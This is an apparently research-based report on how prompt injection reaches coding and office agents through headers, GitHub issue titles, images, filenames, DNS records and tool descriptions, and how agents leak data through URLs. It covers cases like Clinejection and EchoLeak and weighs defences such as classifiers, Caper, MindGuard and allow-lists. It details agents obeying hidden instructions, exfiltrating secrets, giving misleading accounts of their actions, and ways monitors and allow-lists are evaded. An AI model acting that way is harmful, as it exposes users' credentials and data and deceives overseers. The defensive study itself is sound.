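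Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, acknowledged that risky actions might get through for lack of context about the user's environment. In August, Anthropic reported that it had since given the classifier more of this context. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic mainly added three things to what the classifier works with:

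- whether a repository, which holds a project's files and their history, is public or private
- the current state of git, the program that manages that history
- rules about where secrets and other sensitive data may go, with a check on whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not estimate auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use.

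The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had been given, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from metadata. A classifier that knows a repository is public still needs a rule against putting confidential files there. Anthropic added the new facts and the new rules at once, and doesn't report results with only one or the other. It also doesn't give a false-positive rate for the new version, so part of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of every kind. The result is consistent with the earlier classifier lacking facts it needed, but it isn't evidence that the classifier had overlooked fields already in its input.

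Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself to check for such work and gives the classifier the result. The check includes new files that git isn't tracking yet, even if the project's settings would normally hide them. The agent has no part in this check, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Repository visibility is harder to establish. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its address, the settings or the conversation indicate otherwise. If the agent runs a command to check, the classifier gets the command but not the output, so the user may have to state in a message that the repository is public even though the agent has just found this out.

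A missing fact doesn't always lead auto mode to block an action. Auto mode blocks a command that would delete a whole folder if the command gives the folder's location only as a variable and the classifier can't find the variable's value. But it doesn't block an upload just because the repository's visibility is unknown, and instead applies its other rules to the content. The first policy causes some extra interruptions. The second avoids them but relies more on the classifier's judgment of the content.

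Many of auto mode's current rules depend on peripheral fields. Anthropic lists rules against posting a link to a public sharing service if the URL contains the shared content, and against uploading a file whose name, path or type marks it as sensitive. Another requires extra scrutiny of uploads to a branch with a name like `production`. These rules show that Anthropic expects harm in such fields and has instructed the classifier to check them. Anthropic has published no figures on how often the classifier applies each rule correctly.

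Wu and colleagues built Caper, which shows the monitor a command's effects before the monitor decides whether to keep them. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network turned off, and records what happens. It then gives the monitor, which is another model, the command, the conversation, and a short report of the files that changed, the protected files that the command read, and any connections it attempted. If the monitor blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

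Wu and colleagues tested Caper against six other systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. In one test, 102 tasks asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Caper let the harm through in 7.8% of these tasks, and each of the other systems did so in at least 35.3%. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of those. Text-based monitors tended to block both the dangerous and harmless versions. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict the effects instead of observing them, harm fell but false alarms did not.

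This test suits Caper because Caper's designers built the tasks around harm that the command text doesn't reveal. On a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the gap was smaller but still large: harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

Caper's results also complicate the case for showing a monitor less. Its monitor gets the new report as well as shortened tool results, which auto mode withholds. But the report leaves out nearly everything the computer recorded. In one example, Caper reduced 165 kilobytes of raw records to 3.4 kilobytes, and the report lists how many events of each kind it omitted. The monitor gets more of the facts that determine an action's effect, with very little of the surrounding detail.

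Caper can do this only for effects it can undo. It can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back an email, so it turns off the network during the trial run. If Maria's agent sent its email through a shell command, the report would show an attempted connection to the mail service the farm uses every day. The monitor would still have to read the command to find the stranger's address in `bcc`.

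## Instructions placed in headers, titles, filenames and tool descriptions

In Maria's case, the instruction to copy in a stranger was in the title of a supplier's report. She had no reason to study the title, but her agent read it with everything else. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a coding agent takes in its user's requests, project files and outside data as a single stream of text. An instruction can therefore work from a title, filename or technical header, not just from a paragraph, if a program copies that field into the model's input.

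### What the fetching tool passes on

When an agent requests a web page, the server returns the page along with response headers, which are named values such as the date or the content type. Browsers use these headers but don't display them. Whether an agent sees them depends on the tool that fetches the page. A tool that extracts only the readable text discards the headers, while a command that prints the full response puts them into the model's input. An agent can therefore receive headers without looking for them. In tests reported in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), an everyday task such as checking that a website was up was enough to bring the headers into the model's input.

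The fetching tool also affects how well the model can tell where text came from. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injected instructions from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that carried them. Each model received each page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total.

| What the model received | Runs in which it followed the instruction | Runs that failed |
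|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML, with its comments and metadata | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models obeyed most often when they got plain text, probably because stripping the markup makes a hidden sentence look like ordinary text. The other forms preserve signs that the sentence was, for example, in a comment or in a part of the page that people can't see. Many of the longer inputs exceeded a model's capacity, but excluding these failed runs raises the figures in the last two rows only to about 1.4% and 0.3%.

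The experiment compares response formats rather than fields. Of the four formats, only the raw response includes headers, so an instruction in a header couldn't reach the model in the other three. A tool that discards headers blocks any instructions in them, but a tool that discards markup can make other hidden instructions more effective. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

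### What websites put in their headers

Andrews also measured how often websites use headers to address AI systems. She works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in this risk. She examined the headers of 217,097,223 responses, 10% of the September 2026 crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In this sample, 7,959 sites sent at least one header meant for an AI system.

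Almost all of these headers were harmless. They came from 7,271 sites that pointed agents to another resource, usually an `llms.txt` file, which describes a site for language models. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and in 136 cases it had. A server that can recognise agents could also send them text that it doesn't send to people, so someone who checked the page in a browser wouldn't see it. Andrews recommends checking important sites with a request labelled as coming from an agent.

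Only 30 sites attempted prompt injection, 24 of them in a header named `X-AI`. Andrews classified 22 of the 30 as pranks. The few that tried to trigger real actions could succeed only if the agent had the necessary access, such as the ability to run commands or change a database.

Her results also show why a monitor can't just look for suspicious header names. She found 283 names aimed at AI, but another 1,709 sites matched her AI keywords without addressing AI. A detector that checked only names would have wrongly flagged 910 of those sites, or about 30 for every site with an injection attempt, before counting the thousands of harmless pointers. Andrews advises companies to base alerts on what the agent does after it fetches a page. Google had a similar problem when it searched the text of pages in Common Crawl, because many matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

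In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code with headers of her own. By default, the models found the headers but didn't act on them. In nine runs, the prompt told them to do what the site said, and they complied in seven. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. It's debatable whether complying was a mistake, since the user had asked for it. The risk is that someone could write such a prompt with only the visible page in mind and unknowingly give the headers the same authority.

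Khodayari and colleagues found many more instructions in headers than Andrews did. Headers held 7,887 of the 15,387 injections they confirmed, on about 1,640 hosts. This is consistent with Andrews's low count, because only 285 of the 2,042 hosts with injections of any kind came from Common Crawl. Most of the rest came from Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, which they had searched specifically for suspicious phrases. A single source may also account for much of the header total, since one header name appeared on 1,017 hosts and one template on 1,018, and these are probably largely the same hosts.

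Most of these injections had mild purposes. Over half were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce nonsense, and many others were meant to stop them from reusing a site's content. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract private information.

Some attackers use hidden fields to try to steal money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. The attackers placed instructions in text outside the visible page and in JSON-LD, a block of structured data that search engines read. One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and tried to make coding agents pay $3 for a worthless licence key. Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, and four made the payment. The test shows that the method can work, but not that anyone's agent paid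 the attackers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes someone using a page's meta tag, a field for information about the page, to steer payments towards a donation link.

### Titles on GitHub

An agent may act on the title of a pull request before anyone reads it, even though people can easily see it. GitHub can start a program automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue (a bug report or other request). Many projects use this to run AI agents that review code or sort issues. These agents read text from strangers, often on machines that also hold passwords and access keys.

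In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published demonstrations of attacks on three such agents. He developed two of the attacks with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. According to his report, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), only the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review used the title of a pull request. Google's Gemini CLI Action followed instructions in an issue's title and comments. GitHub's Copilot agent followed a comment in the issue's source text that GitHub doesn't display on the page. All three agents disclosed access keys.

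In the Anthropic case, the hijacked agent was the security reviewer. The software inserted the title directly into the agent's prompt and did not limit which tools the agent could use. The agent ran the commands given in the title and published the keys as if they were a finding from its review. The commands' output also appeared in a log that, according to Guan, people rarely check. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests from outside copies of the project, so this attack threatened only projects that had given those pull requests access to their secrets.

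The Copilot attack depended more on what people couldn't see, because a person had to assign the issue to the agent and saw only a harmless request. GitHub had three further defences, but none examined the incoming issue. One removed keys from the environment of the agent's commands, but not from other programs on the same machine. Another scanned the agent's changes for keys in their usual form and missed encoded ones. The third restricted network connections but had to allow GitHub itself, where the agent put the stolen data.

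The vendors' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command the attack had used, and updated its documentation. It also said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. According to an update from Guan in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design and said it was exploring further restrictions. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different instructions, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

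Someone has used a GitHub issue title in a real attack. Cline, a widely used coding agent, had an AI agent that sorted new issues on its GitHub page. In *Clinejection*, the researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that the workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt and let the agent run any command. In Khan's own copy of the project, the agent obeyed a planted title in every test. The agent described its command as installing a helper package, so a reviewer would not have learned from the description what the package did. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and published it on February 9 after several unanswered messages.

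By then, an unknown person had found Khan's public test project and copied the method. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack with the help of an AI investigation tool. On January 28, the attacker opened an issue on Cline's real page with an instruction in the title. About five minutes later, the attacker closed the issue and changed its title to "user error", so anyone who looked at it afterward would have found nothing suspicious. The issue has since disappeared, but Bargury recovered the original title from a public archive of GitHub activity.

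The attack gave the intruder access to the system that builds Cline's releases, and from there a token for publishing them. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow soon after Khan's post, but deleted the wrong token when it tried to revoke the stolen one. On February 17, someone used the stolen token, which still worked, to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. The number of affected machines may differ, since one machine can download a package more than once.

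OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the attacker left Cline's main program unchanged. Bargury therefore thinks the attack was closer to a security researcher's demonstration than to a malicious campaign. But the attacker acted without permission, and the attack affected real users. The title would have been visible to a monitor with access to the agent's input, but the workflow allowed the agent to act on it before a person had reviewed anything.

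### Images and filenames

A better test of whether reviewers overlook a field would put the same instruction in two places and compare the results. Ghostcommit, a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, comes close to this. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* (Cyber Security News) reports that the researchers first submitted a pull request containing a plain-text instruction to steal secrets. Two automated reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as a serious problem. When the researchers moved the instruction into an image and added a harmless-looking text file that referred to it, neither reviewer flagged the new version.

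The second version also split the attack between two files, and neither the text file nor the visible change contained an open request to steal anything. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of moving the text into the image from the effect of the split. The title of the researchers' own account, listed in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, ends in "The AI code reviewer never opened it". If that is right, the reviewers missed the attack because they never saw the image's contents, and a model better at spotting malicious instructions would have missed it too.

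Unlike the reviewers, the agent opened the image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the text file was `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read for a project's conventions. When a developer later gave the agent an ordinary task, it followed the reference to the image, read a file of secrets and wrote them into the project's code in disguised form. Claude Sonnet obeyed the instructions in the coding tools Cursor and Google's Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tested there. Malwarebytes names no vendor fix. It recommends inspecting attachments that aren't text, limiting agents' access to secrets, and watching for unusual attempts to read them.

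A filename can reach an agent even if nobody opens the file. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) describes a flaw in version 1.10.7 of Windsurf, an AI code editor. In one mode and with one model, the software added a file's name to the user's prompt, and the agent could then follow instructions in that name. Tenable's advisory, *TRA-2025-47* (2025), rates the risk as medium. Liu and colleagues write that the flaw allowed data theft without any user action, but Tenable scored the flaw as requiring user action. Tenable's vulnerability entry doesn't name a fixed version. The case shows that filenames can carry instructions, but a flaw in one product doesn't show how often attackers use them.

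### A payload in DNS

Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, demonstrated an attack in which, unlike those above, the agent doesn't read the harmful instruction. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) placed the payload in a DNS TXT record. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses, and its TXT records can hold any text that a domain's owner chooses.

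In the demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installed the required software and tried to start the project, but got an error message that included a setup command. It ran the command, as a developer might, which started a script that fetched the TXT record and ran its contents. This gave the attacker control of the developer's account on that machine. The developer saw only two routine status messages.

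Each possible reviewer had only part of the evidence. A scanner that checked the project's files could find a DNS lookup but not the text it would return. A network monitor could record an ordinary-looking request for a name. The agent had the error message and the setup instructions, and Claude Code's input probe, which scans what the agent reads, would have had only the same ordinary text. Because the payload was outside the project, the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history.

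Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch the payload. This is true of the text in the DNS record, but the project's files included a script that ran whatever the lookup returned. A careful reviewer could object to that script without knowing what the record contained. Caper, which runs a command with the network off before allowing it, might have reported the attempted lookup but couldn't have observed the payload's effects.

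Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code. They do not mention any product change made in response to their demonstration.

### Tool descriptions

Applications that use the Model Context Protocol load the name, parameters and description of every available tool into the model's input before the agent starts work. In a tool poisoning attack, an attacker offers a tool whose description contains a hidden instruction. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two results. The agent may make a call unrelated to the user's request, such as reading a private key when the user asked for a new folder. Or it may choose the right tool but change an argument, such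 as the recipient of an email.

The poisoned tool never has to run. Suppose Maria had installed a calendar tool from an unknown developer, and its description told agents to copy a stranger on her emails. Her agent would call the ordinary `send_email` tool, and the calendar tool would not appear in a log of the agent's actions. Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, the log would also omit the calendar tool's description. A monitor might still notice the stranger's address in `bcc`, but an investigator would have trouble finding out how it got there.

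Wang and colleagues built MindGuard to trace such a call to its source. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to earlier parts of its input as it writes. They observed that in a normal call, the model's attention centres on the user's request and the description of the tool it is calling. In a poisoned call, the model pays unusually strong attention to a tool that it doesn't call, and less to the user's request. MindGuard looks for this pattern in three steps:

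1. A parser divides the model's input into parts, such as the user's request and each tool, and records where each part begins and ends.
2. A second program builds a graph of how strongly each part influenced the call, based on the attention weights. Before it does so, it filters out pieces of text that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.
3. A detector compares the influence of tools that the agent didn't call with the other influences on the same call. If one of these tools has too much influence, the detector flags the call and identifies the tool.

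Wang and colleagues want every malicious tool T to satisfy I(T, c) ≤ θ, where I is the tool's influence on a call c and θ is a preset limit. A defender usually doesn't know which tools are malicious, so MindGuard looks for unusual influence instead. The third step uses a relative comparison because normal attention levels differ between sets of tools. A company can also use the graph to enforce a policy on which sources may influence a given kind of call.

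In tests, MindGuard detected poisoned calls with an average precision of 94% to 99% and correctly identified the responsible tool in 95% to 100% of cases. It took less than a second per call and didn't require the model to process any additional text. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks poisoned calls above normal ones across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-negative or false-positive rate at the threshold a company would use. It also depends on the share of poisoned calls in the test, which is probably much higher than in ordinary use.

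Wang and colleagues treat attention as a practical signal and don't claim it fully explains a model's decisions. A harmless tool description might produce the same pattern, for example by telling the agent to look up an address with another tool before creating an appointment. MindGuard also doesn't cover calls to the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues leave to ordinary permission systems.

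MindGuard's main practical limit is that it needs access to the model's internal attention weights. Model providers and organisations that run open models on their own computers have this access. If Maria's farm used a commercial model over the internet, it couldn't run MindGuard itself and would have to rely on the provider or read each tool's description before installing it.

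## Data leaving through URLs and tool arguments

As with the link in Maria's email, requesting a web page sends any text in the page's address to the server, whose owner can read it in the logs. An attacker can get Maria's sales figures without her agent writing to anyone, if the agent requests a page from the attacker's server with the figures in the address. The server can reply with an ordinary page or with nothing, because it has already received the figures.

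Other programs can make the request for the agent. If an answer contains an image, the program displaying it usually loads the image automatically. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links, and PromptArmor, an AI security firm, points out that fetching a preview sends the same kind of request as clicking the link. In these cases the agent makes no outgoing tool call. The data is in a URL in the answer's source text, but the reader sees only the image or preview.

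In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three things such a theft needs: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate outward. Maria's agent has all three, since it reads her files, opens suppliers' reports and sends email. Removing its email tool wouldn't be enough if it could still open links. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out.

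Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often an agent's final answer shows that it has leaked data. They gave a secret to an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and asked it 480 times to summarise a web page. Each page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers ran. The agent contacted the server in 423 runs (88%). Its final answer looked harmless in 95% of those runs, so a monitor that read only the answers would have had something to notice in about 5% of the successful attacks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

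The position of the instruction made little difference. In the simplest version of the attack, the agent obeyed in all 30 runs when the instruction was in the page's body, title or link text, and in 29 of 30 when it was in the page's hidden description. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs when told to send the secret in four pieces, compared with 238 of 240 when told to send it whole. But a short piece of a secret can look like routine data, so a monitor that checks each request separately may not flag any of them.

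These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a real product, because Lan and colleagues put the secret directly into the model's input and gave the agent almost no other instructions. The finding about harmless answers depends less on that setup, and the two cases below show the same thing in commercial products.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. They describe the vulnerability in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

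When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material, even if the employee had never opened the email. Instructions in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive information it had into the URL of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

Microsoft had several controls that might have stopped this:

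| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions | The email resembled ordinary business correspondence |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It didn't recognise every way of writing a link or an image |
| A browser rule that limits where images may come from | A permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
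| References to the sources of an answer | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The browser rule, an allow-list of destinations, worked as written. It blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed a request to Microsoft Teams, which then contacted that server. The URL of the Teams request contained both the attacker's address and the stolen data. A monitor could have found them there, but only if it read beyond the domain name.

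According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image or link. A log of Copilot's tool calls would not have helped much either, because the browser sent the data. The evidence was in the unformatted text of the answer and in the browser's network traffic.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. This removes one of Willison's three conditions, but it also makes Copilot's answers ignore some relevant emails. Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers, and nobody has reported a real theft. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product in use.

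A security researcher had already told OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023 that images could be used to steal data, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft responded that May by restricting where Bing Chat could load images from. EchoLeak got past the same kind of restriction in 2025.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, leaked data through an argument of a tool call. Those products include Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a document with a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should, but then adds what it finds to an attacker's web address and passes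 that address to its tool for opening pages.

PromptArmor found that turning off web search for Rovo didn't stop it from contacting outside sites, though an administrator might reasonably expect it to. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool for opening pages. That tool accepted addresses the agent had composed itself, and Rovo opened them without asking the user for approval. A user who returned to the chat later would see Rovo's suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft.

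PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, received a case number, and followed up twice. It published on August 5 after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmed fix as of August 8. It also disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", because the user must give Rovo the document and make a request. The finding about the web search setting comes from PromptArmor alone.

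Another security company, Varonis, found a different attack. A link to Rovo could contain a complete prompt as a URL parameter, and Rovo ran the prompt when a signed-in user clicked the link. In the demonstration, Rovo put private data into the URL of an image on an outside server and fetched the image, which sent the data to that server. Atlassian fixed this flaw on its servers on July 8 and paid a bounty of $6,000. According to The Hacker News, neither company reports any use of these attacks against a real organisation.

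A monitor had a better chance of stopping the leak from Rovo than the one from Copilot, because the stolen text was in the URL that Rovo passed to its tool. A program that checked tool calls before they ran could have read the URL and blocked the request.

### A comparison of defences

In Lan and colleagues' tests, telling the agent to ignore instructions from web pages reduced successful attacks from 30 of 30 runs to 20 of 30. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference on its own, and 17 attacks still succeeded when the two measures were combined. With a destination allow-list, the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and every attempt was blocked. There were also no leaks with filters that inspected the contents of the address, but the agent attempted far fewer thefts in those runs. Such filters act only after the agent has written its request, so they should not affect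 how often it tries, which makes these results hard to interpret.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared more kinds of defence in a laboratory setting. The secret was a made-up string, and the mock tools recorded their arguments without sending anything. The agent's task was to summarise a web page. Its rules said that it could send the secret only to one trusted host and must not show it to the user. The agent made a single decision, either to finish with a reply or to post data to an address.

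Each trial had two runs, one with a clean page and one with a poisoned page containing an instruction to leak the secret. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned one. This rule was meant to exclude leaks that would have happened without the instruction.

GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials when the poisoned page used one of ten common types of attack. Rahman and Kim then reframed the request, either by presenting the secret as a routine technical value that the outgoing data needed or by giving the destination a name that resembled the trusted host. With these changes, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials (40%), including every trial for two of the eight variants. Reframing also raised the rate sharply for four of the other five models they tested.

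The reframed attacks exploited the same kind of inattention in the agent that this report describes in monitors. The agent treated the secret as one more setting to fill in. In one case, its accompanying message described the action as posting the page's content to the trusted collector. A monitor that relied on this message would have concluded that the destination was safe, even though the address in the same record showed that it wasn't.

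The 40% figure is rough. A repeat of the reframed tests produced 51 leaks in 160 trials, compared with 64 the first time. When Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the most successful pages in five ways, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions, so the average depends heavily on which pages they wrote. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works best.

They tested several defences against the reframed attacks on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B:

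| Defence | How it works | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model gets its rules and the page in one input | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel | The model gets the page in a part of the input reserved for outside data | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | Developers also train the model to ignore instructions in that part | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | One model chooses the action, and another reads the page | 0% |
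| Destination allow-list | A program blocks posts to any host except the trusted one | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows could be chance, but none of these defences brought the rate close to zero. SecAlign did stop a simple injection of the kind it was trained to resist in all 20 trials, so its failure here was probably not due to a setup error.

The planner and reader split is a simplified version of CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. The planner has the secret and writes the tool call without seeing the page, which the reader summarises without access to the secret. An instruction on the page can distort the summary, but it can't reach the planner. Rahman and Kim counted no leaks in 80 reframed trials, but they reported one slip by the planner in 100 trials with the openly worded attacks.

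The split preserved most of the agent's usefulness, with adequate summaries of 9 out of 10 clean pages. But summarising is an easy case, because the planner can choose the action without knowing what the page contains. If Maria asked her agent to send the report to everyone Tom listed in his last message, the reader would have to extract the addresses for the planner's email. A stranger's address in Tom's message could still end up in the `to` field, even though the planner never read the message. Rahman and Kim didn't test a task of this kind.

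The allow-list's leak rate is 0% by definition, because the table counts a leak when the secret goes to a host other than the trusted one, and the allow-list blocks every post to such a host. The result confirms that a program can enforce the rule without understanding the attack. It doesn't show how well such a list would work for an agent with many legitimate destinations.

### A guard that has to recognise the secret

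Rahman and Kim also built a guard that allowed outgoing posts to any host unless they contained the secret. The first version looked for the exact string. When a page told GPT-4o to encode the secret before sending it, this version reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50%. The next version decoded the encodings that Rahman and Kim had anticipated and stopped all of those leaks. Of the encodings they then tried without preparing the guard for them, GPT-4o reliably produced one, and the guard missed it in all 20 trials.

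The guard received the complete argument each time but failed to recognise what it contained, so neither the log nor the choice of fields caused the failure. The allow-list avoids this problem because it checks only the destination, and an attacker can't encode the destination without sending the data somewhere else.

Using a model to look for the attack can work better than using a program to look for the secret. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o mini each poisoned page and asked whether it contained an instruction to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. The model flagged all 80 reframed pages, all 30 pages that used the unfamiliar encodings, and no clean pages. When the same model acted as the agent, it leaked the secret in 62.5% of reframed trials.

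A model told to look for the attack could therefore detect it in the pages. This is encouraging for monitors, but the detector read the incoming page, not the outgoing argument, so the test doesn't show whether it would notice a secret in a URL. Its prompt also described the behaviours to look for, and Rahman and Kim treat the 100% result as an upper bound. An attacker who knew about the detector might write a page to fool it.

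Much of the difference may come from the instructions rather than the role. GPT-4o, acting as the agent, leaked the secret in none of 120 trials when Rahman and Kim told it not to send the secret "in any form" and listed the same behaviours. Without the words "in any form", the list did not help, and the agent leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current products. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open models in the study are small. The Trajectory Labs tests of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that newer models differ widely in how often they obey injected instructions. The agent in the study also made only one decision per trial, while a real agent might try another route after a guard refused its request, or spread the secret over several calls.

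Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked the secret in none of 48 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. They don't know what protected it. They counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, so they would have missed a secret in an address that it requested in the background. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, checking only the reply would have missed 95% of the successful attacks.

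### The costs and gaps of an allow-list

Unlike a monitor that judges intentions, a destination check can work even when a harmful request looks authorised. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an exercise in which a phishing message led an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks, as auto mode did with 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts. A fixed allowlist of network destinations would block the transfer no matter who requested it, provided the outside address was not on the list.

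The same rigidity blocks harmless actions. If Maria limited her agent's email to Tom and a few regular contacts, she would have to add every new customer by hand. An agent that does web research needs far more destinations. OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites cause frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking. A company that lengthens the list to avoid this also gives an attacker more places to send data.

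Even a short list of approved sites can be too permissive. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported in October 2025 that the approved sites for Claude's code execution included Anthropic's service for developers. Anyone with an account there can upload files, so an injected instruction could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's account. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated such a theft in Cowork with a folder of confidential real estate files, and the upload passed the destination check because it went to Anthropic.

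A legitimate upload and a theft used the same site address but different access tokens, and the token determined which account received the files. According to InfoQ, Anthropic now sends this traffic through a program that accepts only the token it issued for the user's session. This fix relies on the token, a field that the tool-call logs described earlier leave out.

Many ordinary services have the same weakness. GitHub had to allow its Copilot agent to contact GitHub, and Guan's attack put the stolen keys there. PromptArmor warns that other commonly approved sites can carry data out, so a company has to consider what strangers can do on a site before approving it. Some trusted sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a check that covers only the first address can approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. EchoLeak used a permitted service in a similar way.

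Where an agent needs open access to the web, one alternative is to track where data came from. Rahman and Kim suggest labelling the secret when it enters the agent's input and blocking any output derived from it, whatever its form. They note that a company can't add this to a product from outside if the product doesn't show how it produced an argument. Lan and colleagues propose labelling text from web pages instead. If that text influenced an argument of a network request, the software could block the request, ask the user about it or log it for review. Neither team tested its proposal.

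OpenAI instead checks the whole address. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, keeps a list of addresses that are already public, and ChatGPT can automatically load any address on the list. An address containing Maria's sales figures almost certainly wouldn't be there. If an address isn't on the list, OpenAI has the agent look for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. When its software detects that a request would pass such information to a third party, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation.

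This safeguard compares a URL with those of public pages, so it can trigger warnings for harmless pages that are new or private. It also can't determine whether a stranger's email address belongs in `bcc`, because that address may be public too and the email's contents are not part of it.

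## What tests show about how monitors weigh the fields they see

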